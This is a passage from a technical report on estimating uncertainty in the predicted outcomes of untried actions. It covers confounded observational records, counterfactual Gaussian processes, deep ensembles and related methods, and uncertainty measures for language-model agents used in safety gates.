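The posterior variance cannot reveal a hidden confounder because, with fixed settings, it depends only on the recorded inputs. If the log omits severity, the model treats the 500 restarts as repeated trials under the same conditions and gives a narrow prediction. The fan controller has the same weakness. If operators made deep cuts only on cold nights, and nobody recorded the air temperature, the records would show deep cuts followed by low peaks. The model would then predict a low peak, with low variance, for a deep cut on a hot afternoon.

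### The counterfactual Gaussian process

Schulam and Saria describe a medical case that Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. A model of deaths from pneumonia predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because an existing policy was to admit them directly to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they might have given asthma patients less care. Training only on untreated patients would not solve the problem, because doctors had chosen whom to leave untreated.

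The *counterfactual Gaussian process* predicts how a measurement such as lung capacity will develop under a specified sequence of treatments. The data are series of measurements and treatments at irregular times. One part of the model describes when measurements and treatments happen, another describes which treatment doctors choose given the patient's history, and a Gaussian process describes the measurements given the treatments so far. The program fits all three parts by maximising their joint likelihood. To make a prediction, the analyst uses only the Gaussian process and enters the treatment plan being considered, which can be no treatment. An ordinary forecast averages over the treatments that doctors would probably give next, so it depends on their habits.

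The method relies on assumptions like those above. The doctors' choices, the timing of those choices, and the timing of measurements must not depend on unrecorded information that predicts the patient's future. Schulam and Saria point out that one cannot test these assumptions from the data.

Schulam and Saria tested the method on simulated patients, following a health marker for 24 hours. They trained an ordinary model and a counterfactual one, both built from the same mixture of Gaussian processes, on data from each of two treatment policies. Patients with a low marker were more likely to receive treatment under one policy, and patients with a high marker were more likely to receive it under the other. After 12 hours, the models predicted each patient's risk without further treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the same test patients, changing the policy in the training data shifted the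 ordinary model's scores by 0.083 on average and the counterfactual model's by 0.001. The ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.832, while the counterfactual model's stayed at 0.872.

The advantage largely disappeared when they broke the assumptions by simulating a policy that depended on whether a patient belonged to a declining, stabilising or stable group, which the records did not include. The counterfactual model's scores shifted by 0.128 and its AUC fell to 0.829. Based on the scores' rank correlations, about 22 per cent of pairs of patients swapped places in its risk ranking, compared with 18 per cent for the ordinary model. The scores used only the predicted means, so the experiment did not test whether either model's predicted spread was right.

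Schulam and Saria also fitted the model to the records of 428 intensive-care patients to predict creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, under three kinds of dialysis. Including the effects of treatment reduced the average error of forecasts up to 24 hours ahead from about 0.46 to 0.39, but this error was measured on treatments that the patients actually received. For one patient who had no dialysis for the last 100 hours and did not improve, the model predicted an improvement under daily dialysis. Schulam and Saria acknowledge that checking such predictions would require a prospective experiment.

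### Wrong choices from unbalanced records

Even if the records include every confounder, they may contain few examples of one action in some contexts. Sundin, Schulam and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Decision-Making from Imbalanced Observational Data*, study how this affects a choice between two actions. They estimate the probability that the model has the sign of the difference wrong and so prefers the worse action, known as the *Type S error rate*. When the two predictions are normal and independent, the estimate is

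Φ(−|μ₁ − μ₀| / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation for each action, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose a model predicts that a restart will restore service in 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3, and that a failover will take 14 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4. The predicted difference is 4 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, so the probability that the restart is slower is Φ(−0.8), or about 21 per cent. In simulations with 1,200 data sets, Sundin and colleagues found a correlation of around 0.7 between this kind of estimate and the real rate of wrong choices. The estimate can help identify unreliable decisions, but it is not accurate enough to be a guarantee.

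One of their illustrations has the same flaw as the five-step fan cut. For part of the population, the records contain no examples of one treatment, so the predicted outcome of that treatment returns to the prior mean. That value happens to be better than the other treatment's predicted outcome, so the untried treatment wrongly appears to be the better choice.

Sundin and colleagues propose to fill such gaps by asking an expert what would have happened in a past case under the other treatment. Their program picks the question whose answer should most improve the current decision. They tested it on a 747-case version of data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised trial. This version has simulated outcomes and leaves out part of the treated group to make the records unbalanced. The model had only 100 training examples for each decision, and a single answer was enough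 for a statistically significant increase in correct choices. However, the "expert" was a program that returned the simulated outcome with some noise. An engineer's memory of an incident could be wrong in more systematic ways.

### Withholding a recommendation

A gate can also make no choice when there are too few relevant records. In *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020) withhold a treatment recommendation when the epistemic uncertainty about the treatment's effect is high. They measure this uncertainty by how much the predicted difference between treating and not treating varies (its variance) across many plausible versions of the model. The variance is large if the model lacks similar cases for either option. The usual alternative, *trimming*, discards cases whose probability of being treated (propensity) is close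 to 0 or 1.

Propensity can mislead because it is a proportion, and a small proportion of a large group may still be many cases. Jesson and colleagues built a test from images of handwritten digits, with each digit standing for a kind of patient. In 18,000 such images, about 9,000 would be nines, of which 1,000 were treated. Each other digit would have about 1,000 images, half of them treated, except for the twos, which were all treated. A trimming rule would rightly reject the twos, but it could also start to reject nines because their propensity is only one in nine, even though no other digit has more treated or more untreated images. Withholding recommendations when uncertainty was high led to fewer wrong recommendations than trimming.

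They also compared the rules on three benchmarks with simulated outcomes. One was the IHDP data. For another, they removed unmarried mothers from the IHDP training data but kept them in the test. The last, ACIC 2016, came from a data analysis competition. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted treatment effects in the cases that remained, for a model with a separate neural network for each option:

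| Test | Share withheld | Withheld at random | Withheld by propensity | Withheld by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| IHDP, unmarried mothers missing from training | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Uncertainty gave the lowest error for all six kinds of model that Jesson and colleagues tried. Its advantage was greatest when a whole group was missing from the training data, a gap that propensity is not designed to detect. But they assume that there is no hidden confounding. If an unrecorded cause distorts the results for a common kind of case, the model's uncertainty is still low because it has plenty of data on such cases, so the rule accepts the wrong recommendation.

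### Simulating the actions nobody took

A simulator can run every available action from the same starting point, so the outcomes in the data don't depend on what people chose in the past. Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, did this for faults in a simulated chemical plant. In the central problem, a group of sensor readings stops changing. Either a network link has failed or the module that digitises the readings has frozen, and both faults look identical in the readings. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour. After the wrong repair, the plant keeps running on old readings and may drift towards a shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the cause correctly 97 per cent of the time.

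The data set has 9,908 decision points, each with 4 to 35 candidate actions. At every point, the program saved the state of the simulation and ran each candidate from that state four times, with the same random disturbances for all candidates.

Simulation removes the confounding but can introduce another error, because it fixes the cause of the fault, which the operator does not know. On the study's cost scale, either repair costs 2 points, a trace 0.2 and a shutdown 100. Suppose that the two causes are equally likely and that a wrong repair always ends in a shutdown. If the simulated fault is a failed link, repairing the link at once costs 2 points, while tracing first costs 5.2 on average, including the 3 per cent chance of a misleading result. The same comparison holds for a frozen module, so tracing first looks worse whichever fault is simulated. But for an operator who does not know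 the cause, repairing the link at once costs either 2 or 102 points, an average of 52, compared with 5.2 for tracing first.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani uses the term *hindsight labels* for costs based only on the true cause of an incident. To correct them, he ran each ambiguous incident again with the other cause and averaged the costs, weighting each by the probability of its cause given the evidence. With these *belief labels*, gathering evidence was the best choice in 15.5 per cent of ambiguous decisions under the ordinary mix of faults, compared with under 2 per cent with hindsight labels. In a harder set of incidents, it was the best choice with belief labels in 33.1 per cent of ambiguous decisions where the plant had no backup channel for the readings.

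If the probabilities are correct and the second run is a faithful copy, both kinds of label have the same expected value. A rule trained on enough hindsight labels would therefore learn the same costs, but from much noisier data, with labels of 2 or 102 at random instead of 52. On the harder set, the rule trained on belief labels had 11 per cent lower *regret*, the extra cost compared with the best candidate. The reduction was 27 per cent in ambiguous decisions without a backup channel, but there was no significant gain under the ordinary mix of faults.

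Mohammadi Ruzbahani could calculate the probabilities from the simulator's own settings, which are not available for a real plant. The gain remained when the probabilities were moderately wrong, but labels that assumed a single cause did worse than hindsight labels. The incidents were also accidental faults, and an attacker who forged evidence would invalidate the calculation.

### Randomising a small share of decisions

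Randomisation deals with hidden confounders as well as recorded ones, because chance alone determines which cases receive which action. Suppose the company lets its engineers choose the repair in 90 per cent of incidents and tosses a coin to choose between restart and failover in the rest. Out of 1,000 incidents, about 50 would receive a random restart, and roughly half of those incidents would be severe. If 60 per cent of these restarts succeeded, the interval for the success rate would run from about 46 to 74 per cent. This is much wider than the interval of 74 to 82 per cent from the engineers' own choices, but it is centred on the right value. After 10,000 incidents it would narrow to about 56 to 64 per cent.

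If a program chooses the actions, it can log the probability of each choice, and analysts can then use these exact propensities to weight the records. In *Gather or Act?*, the program that generated the decisions chose uniformly among the candidates 30 per cent of the time and logged the propensities. With about 14 candidates, an action that it would not otherwise have chosen had a propensity of about 2 per cent. A record of such an action would count almost fifty times, so a few unusual outcomes could dominate an estimate. Randomising between fewer actions avoids these extreme weights and can also be safer. For example, the fan controller could randomise between cuts of one and two steps without ever trying five, although its records would then provide little evidence about the five-step cut.

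Propensities also matter when the limit is relative to what another policy would have achieved. For example, a rule might require that the processor get no more than 2 °C hotter than it would under the ordinary fan settings. When the controller uses other settings, it can't observe that comparison temperature. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) estimate it from records of the ordinary policy. They train a predictor on some of the records and use its errors on the others to set a margin, so that the estimate is too lenient in at most, say, 1 per cent of cases. If a different policy produced the records, they weight each record by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of choosing the recorded action.

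The tests used a chemical reaction simulator, film ratings and artificial data, with ten random seeds for each. The method kept violations below the permitted 10 per cent, a limit that an unconstrained search far exceeded. A poor predictor made the margin wider, so the program returned to the ordinary policy more often but stayed within the permitted rate. The guarantee did not hold when the weights were wrong.

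If randomising would be impractical or unethical, a gate's threshold may provide a comparison. Suppose the gate sends a person every case with a risk score of 0.3 or more. Cases just below and just above 0.3 should be nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at that score can show the effect of asking a person. Palomba and colleagues apply this method, called *regression discontinuity*, to systems that pass some predictions to people. It requires that the average outcomes under each option change smoothly around the threshold. The result applies only near the threshold, and the most dangerous proposals may be far from it.

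### Allowing for causes nobody recorded

When no experiment is possible, a *sensitivity analysis* calculates how much the estimate could change if there were a hidden cause of a given strength. In the restart example, suppose an unrecorded cause could at most double or halve the odds that the engineers chose a restart, among incidents of the same severity. They restarted the service in 100 severe incidents and succeeded in 30 per cent. In the other 400, a restart might then have succeeded 15 to 60 per cent of the time, so the success rate for restarts across all 500 severe incidents could be 18 to 54 per cent. The range for mild incidents is only 88 to 91 per cent, because the engineers restarted the service in most of them.

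Across all incidents, the success rate of a restart could therefore be anywhere from 53 to 72.5 per cent. The same calculation for failover gives 68 to 76 per cent. The ranges overlap, so a hidden cause of this strength could account for failover's apparent advantage. More records of the same kind would not narrow either range.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) proposes a rule for withholding treatment recommendations. The analyst sets one parameter for statistical uncertainty and another that limits how far the true propensity may differ from the estimated one. The paper recommends trying several values of both to see how many patients would receive no recommendation and how well the policy would work for the rest.

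The records can help in judging a limit, though they cannot show which one is right. In the restart example, severity changes the odds of a restart by a factor of four, from even to 4:1 in mild incidents and 1:4 in severe ones. A limit of two therefore assumes that any hidden cause influenced the engineers less than severity did. If they also relied on something equally important that was not logged, such as a colleague's warning, the limit is too low.

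## Ensembles, neural networks and language models as outcome models

A Gaussian process suits a few hundred trials described by a handful of numbers. It becomes impractical with millions of records, because the computation is too large, or when the context is a camera image, a page of log messages or several hundred sensor readings, because the modeller has no obvious way to define how similar two situations are. A *neural network* learns its own measure of similarity. It passes the inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and transforms the result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on the records, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of records.

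An ordinary neural network predicts one number for each action. It can instead have two outputs, a mean and a variance, and be trained to assign a high probability density to the recorded outcomes. The variance then describes how widely the recorded outcomes scatter around the mean. It does not measure how wrong the mean may be for an unfamiliar action, because no records of similar actions constrained either output. The methods below estimate this possible error by comparing the predictions of networks with different weights.

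### Deep ensembles and the two parts of the variance

In a *deep ensemble*, the members are neural networks trained on the same records. They differ because each starts from different random weights or goes through the records in a different order. For a proposed action, the program runs every member and combines the results. Suppose five members predict the peak temperature for a three-step cut in fan power:

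| Member | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 °C | 2 °C | 4 |
| 2 | 70 °C | 2 °C | 4 |
| 3 | 71 °C | 2 °C | 4 |
| 4 | 72 °C | 2 °C | 4 |
| 5 | 74 °C | 3 °C | 9 |

The ensemble's predicted mean, μ̄, is 71 °C. If each of the M members has mean μₘ and variance σₘ², the total variance is

σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The first term is the mean of the members' variances, here 25/5 = 5. The second is the variance of the members' means, (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5 = 4. Modellers usually interpret the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. The total variance is 9, which gives a standard deviation of 3 °C.

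The limit of 75 °C is therefore 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution gives a 9.1 per cent probability of exceeding it. Averaging the five members' probabilities of exceeding the limit gives 9.3 per cent. If the gate used only the first term, it would calculate 3.7 per cent.

Five members give only a rough estimate of how much an ensemble's members disagree. If their means were random draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation across a very large ensemble could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.4 °C. Many experiments use fewer members. For example, *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), which compares several ways of estimating uncertainty, used three networks that differed only in the order of their training data.

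### Getting a spread from one network

Training several large networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to get a similar spread of predictions from one. *Dropout* switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that predictions don't depend too heavily on any of them. All units are normally on when the network makes a prediction, but *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps switching units off and runs the same action through the network repeatedly, 20 times in *Evidential Transformation Network*. The spread of the results replaces the disagreement between ensemble members as the measure of uncertainty.

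This spread depends on the share of units that the builder chooses to switch off. Suppose the predicted temperature is the sum of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on from the units in the last layer, and dropout applies only there. If the program switches off each unit with probability p, and scales up the others to preserve the mean, the variance is

(p / (1 − p)) Σ cᵢ².

*Evidential Transformation Network* switched off 20 per cent of the units in image classifiers and 10 per cent in language models. With the same weights, the higher rate would give a standard deviation 1.5 times as large. The number of records affects this spread only through the trained weights. The runs are also all variations of one trained network, so they may miss quite different networks that fit the records equally well.

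The *Laplace approximation* places a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network, wider in directions where changing the weights worsens the fit less. The usual version does this only for the last layer. Let φ(x) be the list of values that reach the last layer for action x, and let **S** be the covariance matrix of that layer's weights. The variance of the predicted mean is then φ(x)ᵀ**S**φ(x).

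A builder can add this calculation to an existing network without retraining it, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists as an advantage. But the calculation treats all the earlier layers as exactly right. If those layers turn a two-step and a five-step cut into nearly the same φ, the prediction for the untried five-step cut will be nearly as narrow as the one for the familiar two-step cut.

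The *spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) is designed to prevent this. Its last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, so the variance grows with the distance between φ(x) and the values for past actions. It also limits how strongly each earlier layer can change its input, which helps keep clearly different actions apart. One run gives both the mean and the variance, and a builder can combine several such networks in an ensemble. But if the network did not learn to represent the temperature of the incoming air during training, the variance may stay low on an unusually hot day. Far from the data, the prediction also returns to the prior, as it did for the five-step cut.

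### Tests on changed data

Most of these methods are several years old: dropout sampling dates from 2016 and deep ensembles from 2017. According to *VOLTA* (2026), early work on deep ensembles found that they performed much better than dropout on inputs unlike the training data, and a 2022 comparison also ranked them first at separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Those results explain why ensembles became the standard, but they come from older networks and tasks.

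A newer comparison, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), reached the same ranking. It trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It tested them on ordinary photographs, heavily corrupted ones, and pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the categories. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy and the most reliable confidence, and were best at telling the house numbers from images in the ten categories. Dropout sampling was better than a single network but worse than an ensemble.

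On the corrupted photographs, dropout sampling still improved on a single network, but its accuracy fell from 94 to 58 per cent. The average gap between its stated confidence and its share of correct answers rose from 2 to 25 percentage points. A gate that relied on confidence measured on ordinary photographs would have been very unreliable on the corrupted ones.

Records of actions are usually tables rather than images, and the ranking of methods is less stable on tabular data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested several methods on tabular data, including cases from the tails of the distribution. BatchEnsemble, which needs less compute than a full deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights, had the best uncertainty estimates on a census data set, ahead of the full ensemble. On a breast cancer data set, all the methods were equally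 accurate.

The reported epistemic uncertainty also varied between methods. On the changed census data, it was highest for the deep ensemble and much lower for BatchEnsemble, but on the breast cancer data it was highest for BatchEnsemble. Replacing one method with another would therefore require recalibrating any threshold on disagreement. Both comparisons tested classification, so neither establishes which method best predicts the effect of an untried action.

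### Why the members can agree and all be wrong

The members of an ensemble learn from the same records, so they all lack the same information. If nobody recorded how severe the software incidents were, every member will overestimate how well the restart works. Members can also agree because of the training procedure.

Suppose each member predicts the peak temperature with a linear formula, in which one weight multiplies the size of the cut and another multiplies how many degrees the incoming air is above 20 °C. The air was at exactly 20 °C in every record, so the second weight was always multiplied by zero. It never affected an error, and training left it at its random starting value. Now the controller proposes a cut on a day when the air is at 30 °C. If the starting values had a standard deviation of 0.1, the members' predictions differ by about 1 °C. If each degree of warmer air raises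 the peak by a degree, the predictions are all about 10 °C too low. If the starting values had been ten times as large, the predictions would have differed by about 10 °C after the same training.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives this result for linear models with more weights than records. The members' disagreement in directions that the records leave undetermined is proportional to the scale of the starting weights, which is chosen to make training work well. In an experiment with 60 weights and 20 records, the variance across 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9 per cent. The variance equalled the correct Bayesian variance only where the scale of the starting weights happened to match the prior. Real networks are not linear and rarely train to this limit, so the formula explains how false agreement can arise but does not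 predict how large it will be in a given ensemble.

Young also describes a case, for an outcome with two possible values such as success and failure, in which better training removes the disagreement. Modellers often measure the uncertainty of such outcomes by *entropy*, −Σ p log p, and the disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If half the members predict a 90 per cent chance of success and half predict 10 per cent, the average prediction is 50 per cent, with an entropy of 0.693. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368. If every member predicts 50 per cent, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero.

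In Young's example, a hidden switch determines whether an action succeeds 90 or 10 per cent of the time. Both positions are equally likely, and the records contain no information about the switch, so the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every network learned the same best prediction, a 50 per cent chance of success.

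The ensemble's overall prediction was correct, and a gate could have used it to refuse the action. The error was attributing all the uncertainty to chance. A few trials of the action would reveal the position of the switch, but this error would lead a builder to think that further trials were pointless. Larger networks may have a similar problem. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites work on "epistemic collapse", in which measured epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the network grows.

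### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The variance splits exactly into two terms, but researchers disagree about whether those terms measure what their names suggest. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the usual terms cover too many quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, or the average uncertainty of an ensemble's current members, and these can all differ. In the five-member example, the first term, 5, is the average of noise estimates that range from 4 to 9. It is only the ensemble's current estimate of the variance that would remain with more data.

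In their decision-based approach, uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available choice. If the choice is a single predicted number and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. The reducible part is how much new data is expected to lower the uncertainty, so it depends on how someone collects the data. For example, ten more one-step cuts and ten trials of the five-step cut would reduce the uncertainty about the five-step cut by very different amounts.

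Bickford Smith and colleagues also tested the entropy-based measure of disagreement in simple models where they could calculate everything exactly. With few data, it poorly estimated how much the uncertainty would eventually fall. It better estimated how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which may explain why it works well for choosing what to measure next. They conclude that measures based on the decision should replace the distinction.

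Young's hidden switch strengthens the objection. Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the part that more data would remove, but more records of the same kind would never reveal the switch. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same records would remove and a part that requires a different kind of record. Ten trials of the action itself would reduce the uncertainty from 0.368 to below 0.006, but if only one record in a thousand came from such a trial, at least a quarter of the uncertainty would remain after 780 records.

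Others defend the split as a practical tool. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a model to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty. One part learns to predict the model's reducible errors, and the other learns how much human annotators disagree about the correct label. Across five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without harming the predictions. The aleatoric estimate followed annotator disagreement, and the epistemic estimate was more sensitive to errors and scarce data.

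That result counters the complaint that the two estimates usually rise and fall together, but it doesn't show which data would help. The method also needs a direct measurement of chance, such as repeated trials of the same fan cut. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) have released 13 partly artificial data sets with *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. The correct uncertainty is known for these data sets, so researchers can measure each method's errors instead of only comparing methods with one another.

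Much of the dispute need not affect a gate, because the exceedance probability depends on the total spread. If the system can gather evidence before deciding, the builder has to name that evidence, such as five trials of a three-step cut, and estimate how much it would narrow the prediction. Running the trials shows whether the estimate was right.

### Uncertainty about what to write and about what will happen

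A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. When it works as an agent, its text includes commands to other software. The probabilities of the tokens in a command measure how likely the model was to generate that command, not how likely the command is to have a particular outcome.

For example, an agent that maintains servers may be undecided about which of two idle machines to restart first. Its uncertainty score is high, although either choice is harmless. The same agent may assign a probability of 99 per cent to a command that deletes old backups. Its score is then low, even though it has no information about whether someone still needs the backups and so doesn't know the outcome of deleting them.

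Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, express the difference in a formula. The total uncertainty of a task with T turns is

U(initial request) + Σ [U(action i) + U(observation i)], with i running from 1 to T.

An *observation* is what comes back after an action, such as a customer's reply or the result of a database query. The uncertainty of each action is conditional on what has happened so far, and the uncertainty of each observation is also conditional on the action. The second term in the brackets, the observation's uncertainty, is closer to an outcome model. It is also harder to estimate, because the agent's token probabilities describe its own text, while observations come from people and software that behave differently.

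In a pilot study, Oh and colleagues tested scores based on the agent's side alone. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and measured how well each score separated failed from successful tasks. The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
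| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The token scores average over everything the agent wrote, and the last column uses the confidence the agent reported when asked. None of the scores would be reliable enough for a gate, and for Kimi-K2.5 on the retail tasks the token scores were slightly worse than guessing. The study covers two models and simple averages, so it does not rule out better scores. But a better average would still lack the missing information about customers and databases. Zhang and colleagues find the same gap in work on tool use, where most methods address whether to call a tool but not how to treat errors in what it returns.

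A language model can also act as an outcome model if the builder asks it to estimate, given the context and a proposed command, the probability that the service will recover within a minute. This estimate is about the right quantity, and the builder can compare it with what happens. But it comes from a single model, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the entropy split then assigns all the uncertainty to chance, even when the model lacks a fact that it could look up. Researchers have tried ensembles of language models that share most of their weights and differ only in small trained additions.

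### Measuring confidence during a task

Lin and colleagues surveyed 120 papers and listed five sources of uncertainty for agents: chance, lack of knowledge, unreliable tools and environments, errors that accumulate over a task, and mistakes passed from one agent to another. These sources call for different responses, and a single uncertainty score cannot show which response is appropriate. An ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user, a missing fact is a reason to look it up, and a doubtful search result is a reason to check another source.

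Multiplying the confidence at each step can give the wrong probability that the whole task will succeed, because the outcomes of the steps may be related. Suppose a task requires two steps to succeed and each does so half the time, so the product is 25 per cent. If the same hidden condition makes both succeed or both fail, the task succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If one step succeeds exactly when the other fails, the task never succeeds.

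Lin and colleagues propose an evaluation protocol that compares an agent's confidence with the final result at several checkpoints during a task. At step 10, for example, the evaluator groups the tasks still running by the agent's estimated chance of success, then checks what share of each group eventually succeeded. Each checkpoint needs its own comparison because errors at different checkpoints can cancel out when the results are pooled. If an agent reports a 70 per cent chance of success at 200 early checkpoints, of which 80 per cent lead to success, and at 100 late ones, of which 50 per cent do, the overall success rate is 70 per cent. The agent then appears perfectly calibrated, although it is 10 points underconfident early in the task and 20 points overconfident late in the task.

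They found this kind of late overconfidence in experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. A builder who wants to use such confidence in a gate should at least show that it improves on predictions made from the step number alone.

### Passing uncertain decisions to a larger model

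Even a weak score can be useful if acting on it is cheap. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, combined a small, inexpensive language model with a large one. At each step, the small model first writes out its reasoning and then proposes an action. The program calculates an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the action's tokens. If the score is above a threshold, the program discards the proposal and the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action. The score that worked best, which they call perplexity, is

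u = −(1/L) Σ log pᵢ,

where L is the number of tokens in the action and pᵢ is the probability of each. An action of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.30.

To choose between measuring uncertainty in the action and in the reasoning, they ran the small model Qwen3-80B on 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. GPT-5.2 labeled 1,555 of the 2,411 steps correct and 856 incorrect, though a language model's labels may contain errors. The AUCs for identifying incorrect steps were 0.68 to 0.71 for scores calculated from the action and 0.60 to 0.68 for scores calculated from the reasoning. They used the same 100 tasks to set the threshold so that the large model would make about five decisions per task.

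They then tested the arrangement on 400 ALFWorld tasks and on 200 tasks in MiniGrid, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the success rates were:

| Decisions made by | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68% | 86% |
| Large model at random steps | 77% | 93% |
| Large model at uncertain steps | 81% | 95% |
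| Large model only | 78% | 99% |

On ALFWorld, the combination matched the large model while using it for about 15 per cent of steps. The whole test cost about $16, compared with $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. On MiniGrid, the combination closed most of the gap to the large model.

Most of the improvement came from using the large model at all. On ALFWorld, calling it at random steps gained nine percentage points, and using the uncertainty score to choose the steps gained another four. The two results had standard deviations of 2.6 and 1.1 points, so the four-point difference could be due to chance. But Piatrashyn and colleagues report an advantage over random calls for every pair of models in both environments, which makes a real but modest benefit more likely.

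The timing of the calls is a greater concern for a gate. On ALFWorld, the small model became more uncertain as it went further down a wrong path, so the program often called the large model late. A late call can still rescue a search for a misplaced object, but it can't undo the deletion of a database. The threshold came from tasks that the small model handled alone. Once the large model takes over some steps, the small model faces different situations and its scores change, so the actual number of calls differs slightly from the target.

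### Estimating the present state as well as the future

Sometimes the effect of an action is predictable once the situation is known, and the uncertainty is about the situation. A *world model* predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* that agents usually use such a model only to simulate what would follow a proposed action. For example, a driver who wants to change lanes may simulate several futures, none with a car in the blind spot, and go ahead when the right action was to check the blind spot.

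They propose that the model also maintain a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible present states, which the agent can query directly. In the full design, the model uses the belief to predict the state after an action, then corrects the belief with the next observation.

Suppose the cooling controller's belief includes a 20 per cent chance that dust has blocked the air filter. A two-step cut leads to a peak of 66 °C with a clean filter and 78 °C with a blocked one, with a standard deviation of 1 °C in either case. The exceedance probability is then very close to 20 per cent. If the controller simulates the cut five times, drawing the filter's state afresh for each run, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five runs will have a clean filter.

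Summarising this prediction by its mean and standard deviation would also be misleading. The mean is 68.4 °C and the standard deviation is 4.9 °C, by the same split that applies to ensembles. A normal distribution with those values gives an exceedance probability of only 9 per cent, less than half the correct figure. A gate should keep the two possibilities separate. Given the belief, the useful next step is to inspect the filter.

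Kumar and colleagues tested a simpler version in three text-based environments, including ALFWorld. The main uncertainty about the state was where objects were. In ALFWorld, the program starts by assigning equal probability to every place an object could be. When the agent looks in one place and does not find the object, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the others. If there are ten possible places, each starts at 10 per cent, and after two failed searches the remaining eight are at 12.5 per cent each. The agent can query an object's possible locations before deciding what to do.

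They gave three language models access to the belief, to a program that checks whether a proposed action is valid, or to both. Agents with both did better than agents with neither in every case, and generally better than agents with only one. The strongest model, Sonnet 4.6, gained little in two of the environments, where it already completed most tasks, but gained substantially in the third, where it had to navigate a grid with a limited field of view.

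In two of the environments, agents with the belief did better than agents with only a record of what they had already seen, so the benefit did not come only from better memory. When Kumar and colleagues made some hiding places more likely than others, agents that received the probabilities found objects sooner than agents that received only a list of possible places, though both had similar success by the end.

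In one task, Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg that was in the rubbish bin. Without the belief, it searched the fridge, shelves and drawers until it ran out of steps. With the belief, it skipped places where eggs never appear in the game, eventually tried the bin, and completed the task. The main limitation is that the researchers had written the game's own rules about eggs into the starting probabilities. The experiments therefore show that an accurate belief helps an agent, but not how a system could learn one for a real data centre. The tested version also did not project the belief into the future. Its simulation only checked whether an action was valid, so it could not supply the distribution of outcomes that a gate needs.

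## Predicting several steps ahead

So far, the fan controller has proposed a single cut, held it for ten minutes and predicted one number, the peak temperature. A controller that adjusts the fan every minute can't rely on records of whole ten-minute plans, because even three possible settings per minute give 59,049 different plans. Its outcome model can instead predict one minute ahead, and the program uses each prediction as the input to the next. The quantities the program carries forward, here the processor temperature, make up the system's *state*. An error in one prediction changes the input to the next, so the program has to carry the uncertainty forward too.

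### How an error grows over ten steps

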